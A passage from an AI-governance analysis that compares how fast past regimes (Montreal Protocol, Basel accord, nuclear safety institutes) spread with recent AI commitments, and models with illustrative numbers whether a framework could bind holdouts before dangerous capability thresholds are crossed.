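Even if a framework's members could check one another and lawfully agree, it would still need time to spread. Earlier regimes give a rough idea of how long. The table tracks eight of them from the first serious proposal to near-universal membership. The "most relevant actors" are those whose conduct matters most, such as the largest consumers of ozone-destroying chemicals or the frontier developers of AI.

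| Regime | Proposal | First members | Most relevant actors | Near-universal membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on some genetic engineering | April 1974 | July 1974 | By February 1975 | By February 1975 |
| Nuclear operators' safety institutes | Spring 1979 | December 1979 | About 1980, in the United States | May 1989, worldwide |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989, then China in 1991 and India in 1992 | September 2009 |
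| Basel capital accord | January 1987 | July 1988 | September 1993 | Late 1990s |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | May 2003 | September 2003 | Not yet, as China is outside | Not yet, with just over 100 countries |
| White House AI commitments | May 2023 | July 2023 | Most leading American developers, July 2023 | Never, with 16 companies |
| Seoul AI commitments | November 2023 | May 2024 | Most leading American developers, May 2024 | Not yet, with 20 companies |
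| White House Accord | Late September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Most leading American developers, the same day | Not yet, with 6 companies |

The leading American developers adopted the AI pledges faster than the main actors in almost any other regime adopted theirs, but the pledges have hardly spread beyond the first groups of signatories.

### What made the quick ones quick

The White House Accord went from idea to signing in about a week. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. He sent a draft to other executives, and six companies signed it at a White House lunch the following Tuesday. The text fits on one page and sets no penalties or timetable, which probably made it easier to agree on quickly.

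Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and the head of the chipmaker AMD among those who attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord. CNA still counted the same six members when officials met them on 3 December. Others could still join in the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Microsoft helped to found. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through this group.

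The 2023 commitments grew from seven companies to 16 within a year and then stopped growing. FedScoop notes that xAI was never publicly listed as a signatory. Google and Salesforce published progress reports, and *MIT Technology Review* found that security testing had improved more than public reporting on what models can do. Companies might have done much of this without the commitments.

The Basel capital accord sets the minimum capital that banks must hold against losses. Supervisors had discussed a common standard for years. In January 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on one and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. The other leading financial countries agreed within 18 months, but their banks needed another five years to meet the standard.

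The accord has no legal force, but banks' behaviour changed. Patricia Jackson and colleagues found in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999) that the average capital ratio of large banks in the member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They could not determine how much of the rise the accord caused. Banks also learned to take risks that the rules measured badly.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave outsiders a similar reason to join. When it took effect, 25 months after the first round of talks, its members accounted for roughly four-fifths of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. Universal membership took another 20 years, but most of the late joiners consumed little. An agreement can therefore cover most of an activity long before every country joins, which is encouraging for AI because so few companies can build the most capable models.

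The Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, spread quickly because it creates no new legal duties. States promise to act under laws they already have. China, however, has stayed out for more than 20 years. In 2004 the United States signed boarding agreements with Liberia and Panama, under whose flags a large share of the world's merchant ships sail. Those two agreements probably expanded the initiative's coverage more than dozens of ordinary signatures did. Its effect is hard to judge because governments keep many interceptions secret.

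Two of the regimes spread quickly and demanded a lot of their members. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and all of them had joined within about a year. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that each company feared an accident at another company's plant could force its own to close. The industry's insurer covered only members, and a federal regulator with the power to shut plants down backed the institute. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply during the 1980s. After Chernobyl, operators founded a worldwide association that included Soviet operators.

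This is probably the best precedent for an insurance-based AI framework. But most of the utilities were local monopolies, so a careful one did not lose customers to a careless one.

The genetic engineering moratorium is the only case in which members stopped work. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety rules in February 1975. The scientists had no products to sell, most depended on a few public funders, and the pause lasted only about seven months.

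### Thresholds that developers have already crossed

For some dangers, time may already have run out. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. Seven months later, on 1 September, it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level, where a model can, roughly speaking, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By comparison, the Montreal Protocol took nine months to go from a proposal to its first members, and the Basel accord took 18 months.

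Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and Anthropic judges that this model has reached that level. CB-2 requires a model to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that this model falls short.

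Its successor, Mythos 5.2, came ten weeks later, and Anthropic still places it below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes a test in which teams of specialists used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody has said what score would cross the CB-2 threshold.

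A third threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development due to AI itself. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no such doubling. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

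Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one describes a single model and the other describes the company's direction. But Mowshowitz thinks a confident denial is unjustified, given METR's estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times. That estimate, however, refers to a stronger model that Anthropic has not released.

METR's estimate is hard for others to check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledges that the company removed a lot from the report, partly because the details could show competitors how to go faster. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says AI is speeding up research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He adds that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

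Developers can also change the thresholds they set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for both AI research and new weapons. If a framework relied on developers' own definitions, its members could change its deadline.

### How fast models are taking on longer tasks

The best-known independent measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time.

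GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, and METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated the recent doubling time at about four months.

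A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, a model would reach a one-month horizon in about January 2027 if horizons doubled every 89 days, in spring 2027 if they doubled every four months, and in early 2028 if they doubled every seven months.

These dates are less certain than they look. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the 16-hour figure is a lower bound. A correction in March also lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A model that fails half the time needs supervision, and METR's tasks have clearer instructions than most real projects, and success is easier to check.

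Companies' own examples are harder to compare. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, turning it into steps a computer can check. That would take people far longer than a month. But formal proof suits AI unusually well because the model can use software to check immediately whether each step is valid.

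### When AI might do AI research

The people who expect automation soonest mostly work at AI companies. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Amodei wrote in June that if scaling laws held for another year or two, the result would probably be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These people know about unreleased models, but their companies benefit when investors expect fast progress.

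The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates when it surveyed experts in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median estimate was 2050, and the median estimate from forecasters with excellent records was 2047.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The institute asked about a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could run a research laboratory but not replace a good lawyer would not qualify, though it might be dangerous much sooner. The institute also thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

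There are still good reasons to expect slower progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. OpenAI said in September that it had reached the level of an automated research intern, but humans still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

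Work that is hard to automate can limit the overall speedup from AI. Suppose AI does four-fifths of a laboratory's work ten times faster, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The laboratory as a whole would work about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the laboratory would work only five times faster. Researchers who have to wait weeks for a training run, or who choose the wrong question, gain little from an assistant that writes code quickly.

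Recent progress has also depended on rapidly growing investment, and investment cannot keep growing this fast forever. Spending that doubled every year would be 16 times as large in 2030 as in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied how AI progress depends on computing power, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models will never lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, companies will need a new method, and nobody can predict when they will find one.

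### The timing sum

Suppose members could build a dangerous system in *T* months but stop just before they do. A holdout *L* months behind them builds one in *T* + *L* months, which leaves that long to bind it to the framework. If *T* is 12 and *L* is 4, that is 16 months.

New habits and technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. On this curve, the odds of membership (the covered share divided by the uncovered share) double at a constant rate. If coverage starts at $x_0$ and the odds double every *d* months, coverage *x* after *t* months satisfies

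$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\,2^{t/d}$$

Going from 10% to 90% coverage means going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1. That is an 81-fold increase, or about 6.34 doublings, so the odds must double at least once every

$$d=\frac{T+L}{6.34}\text{ months}$$

The table works this out for several cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | *T* | *L* | Months available | Odds must double every |
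|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 4 | 16 | 2.5 months |
| Longer holdout lag | 12 | 9 | 21 | 3.3 months |
| Danger begins when OpenAI's automated researcher is due | 15 | 4 | 19 | 3.0 months |
| A member at the frontier defects | 12 | 0 | 12 | 1.9 months |
| Members crossed the threshold three months ago | −3 | 4 | 1 | 5 days |
| The same, with a longer lag | −3 | 9 | 6 | 0.9 months |
| Danger begins with AGI in 2050 | 280 | 4 | 284 | 45 months |

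In the starting case, a framework that spread as fast as the Montreal Protocol would be too late, since the protocol took 25 months to cover about four-fifths of consumption of the chemicals it controls. If danger begins only in 2050, even a very slow framework would have time to spread, and hurrying could lock in bad rules.

The White House Accord's members have four months after signing to put minimum standards in place. If every new member needed that long, the starting case would leave 12 months for recruitment instead of 16, and the odds would have to double every 1.9 months. The 10% starting point may also be optimistic. From 2%, a framework needs 8.8 doublings, or one every 1.8 months over the full 16 months.

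### How the answer changes

A holdout that depends on the members' models takes longer to catch up if it can no longer copy new ones. Suppose half of its progress comes from copying. If the members stop and keep their newest models private, the holdout moves at half speed and needs eight months to close a four-month gap. That gives the framework 20 months, so the odds have to double only every 3.2 months. A holdout that could make no progress alone would never catch up. But if the members have already released their newest models, the holdout can keep copying those, and its lag stays close to four months.

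Stopping early in the 12 months would therefore work better against copiers than stopping at the last moment, because there would be less for them to copy.

The smooth curve is also misleading if only a few developers matter. With ten capable developers, coverage rises in steps of ten percentage points, and several developers can join on the same day, as they did in September. The time needed then depends mostly on the most reluctant developers. Suppose seven have joined and each of the other three has a 10% chance of joining in any month, independently of the others. The chance that all three join within 16 months is 54%, and within 21 months it is 71%. If the monthly chance is only 5%, the 16-month figure falls to 18%. If one of them would never join, more time helps only if members use it to bind that developer some other way.

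This is a reason to negotiate first with the few developers and governments that matter most. Kerry and colleagues recommend working outward from a core, but they also expect consensus to take longer because AI raises such a broad range of issues. A short agreement on one danger might therefore reach the important holdouts sooner than a general one.

For cyberattacks, *T* may already be negative, because OpenAI put Astra at its Critical level three months ago. A holdout would have a comparable model around the start of January 2027 if it lags by four months, or around the start of June if it lags by nine. The first date is four weeks before the Accord's minimum standards are due. A new framework could hardly bind anyone by then, so the practical task is to repair software and improve defences before such models spread. The same applies to help with making known biological weapons, which Anthropic's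 models can already provide when unrestrained. Frameworks still have time to cover later dangers, such as the development of new weapons and fully automated AI research.

### Whether an accident would speed adoption

Several of the quick regimes followed an accident or a near miss. Three Mile Island led to the nuclear institute in nine months. The Proliferation Security Initiative began about five months after Spanish forces found missiles hidden on a ship from North Korea and had to let the ship go because they had no legal right to seize the missiles. South Korea hesitated for years before joining the initiative the day after North Korea's nuclear test in May 2009.

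AI has had similar moments. Amodei wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview had made the cyber danger undeniable and that other companies were starting to accept positions Anthropic had long held. But he thought early policy measures were at least a year behind the technology. The Accord came about two and a half months after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. The internal controls it calls for are partly meant to prevent that kind of break-in, so the incident seems to have influenced both its timing and its content.

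A warning can prompt companies to act together even without an attack. In late November, Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for solving mathematical problems on which some encryption relies. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency warned about recent AI discoveries of this kind on 2 December. The same day, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, jointly supported the government's call to adopt stronger encryption. Officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

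The companies could agree in a day because the government had already published the new encryption standards. Also, unlike a company that pauses, a company that upgrades protects itself even if its rivals do nothing. The upgrade itself will take much longer than the statement did, and officials hope to finish it by 2031.

Crises don't always produce rules quickly. When the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, governments set up the Basel Committee within months, but the capital accord came almost 14 years later, and only after a debt crisis in Latin America. The table also leaves out accidents that led to no regime, which can make crises look more effective than they are.

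A crisis also has to come early enough. Suppose the odds of membership double every six months in normal times and every two months after a crisis. For coverage to go from 10% to 90% in 16 months, the crisis must come within the first five months. With 21 months available, it could come as late as the thirteenth month. These numbers are invented too, and they assume that the sense of urgency lasts until the last holdout joins.

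The same event could also speed up the race. Amodei argues that Mythos Preview proved AI models to be tools of "global and national strategic consequence". That gives governments as much reason to want such a model of their own as to want safety rules. A cyberattack by an AI system might therefore persuade some holdouts to join a framework and others to spend more on catching up.
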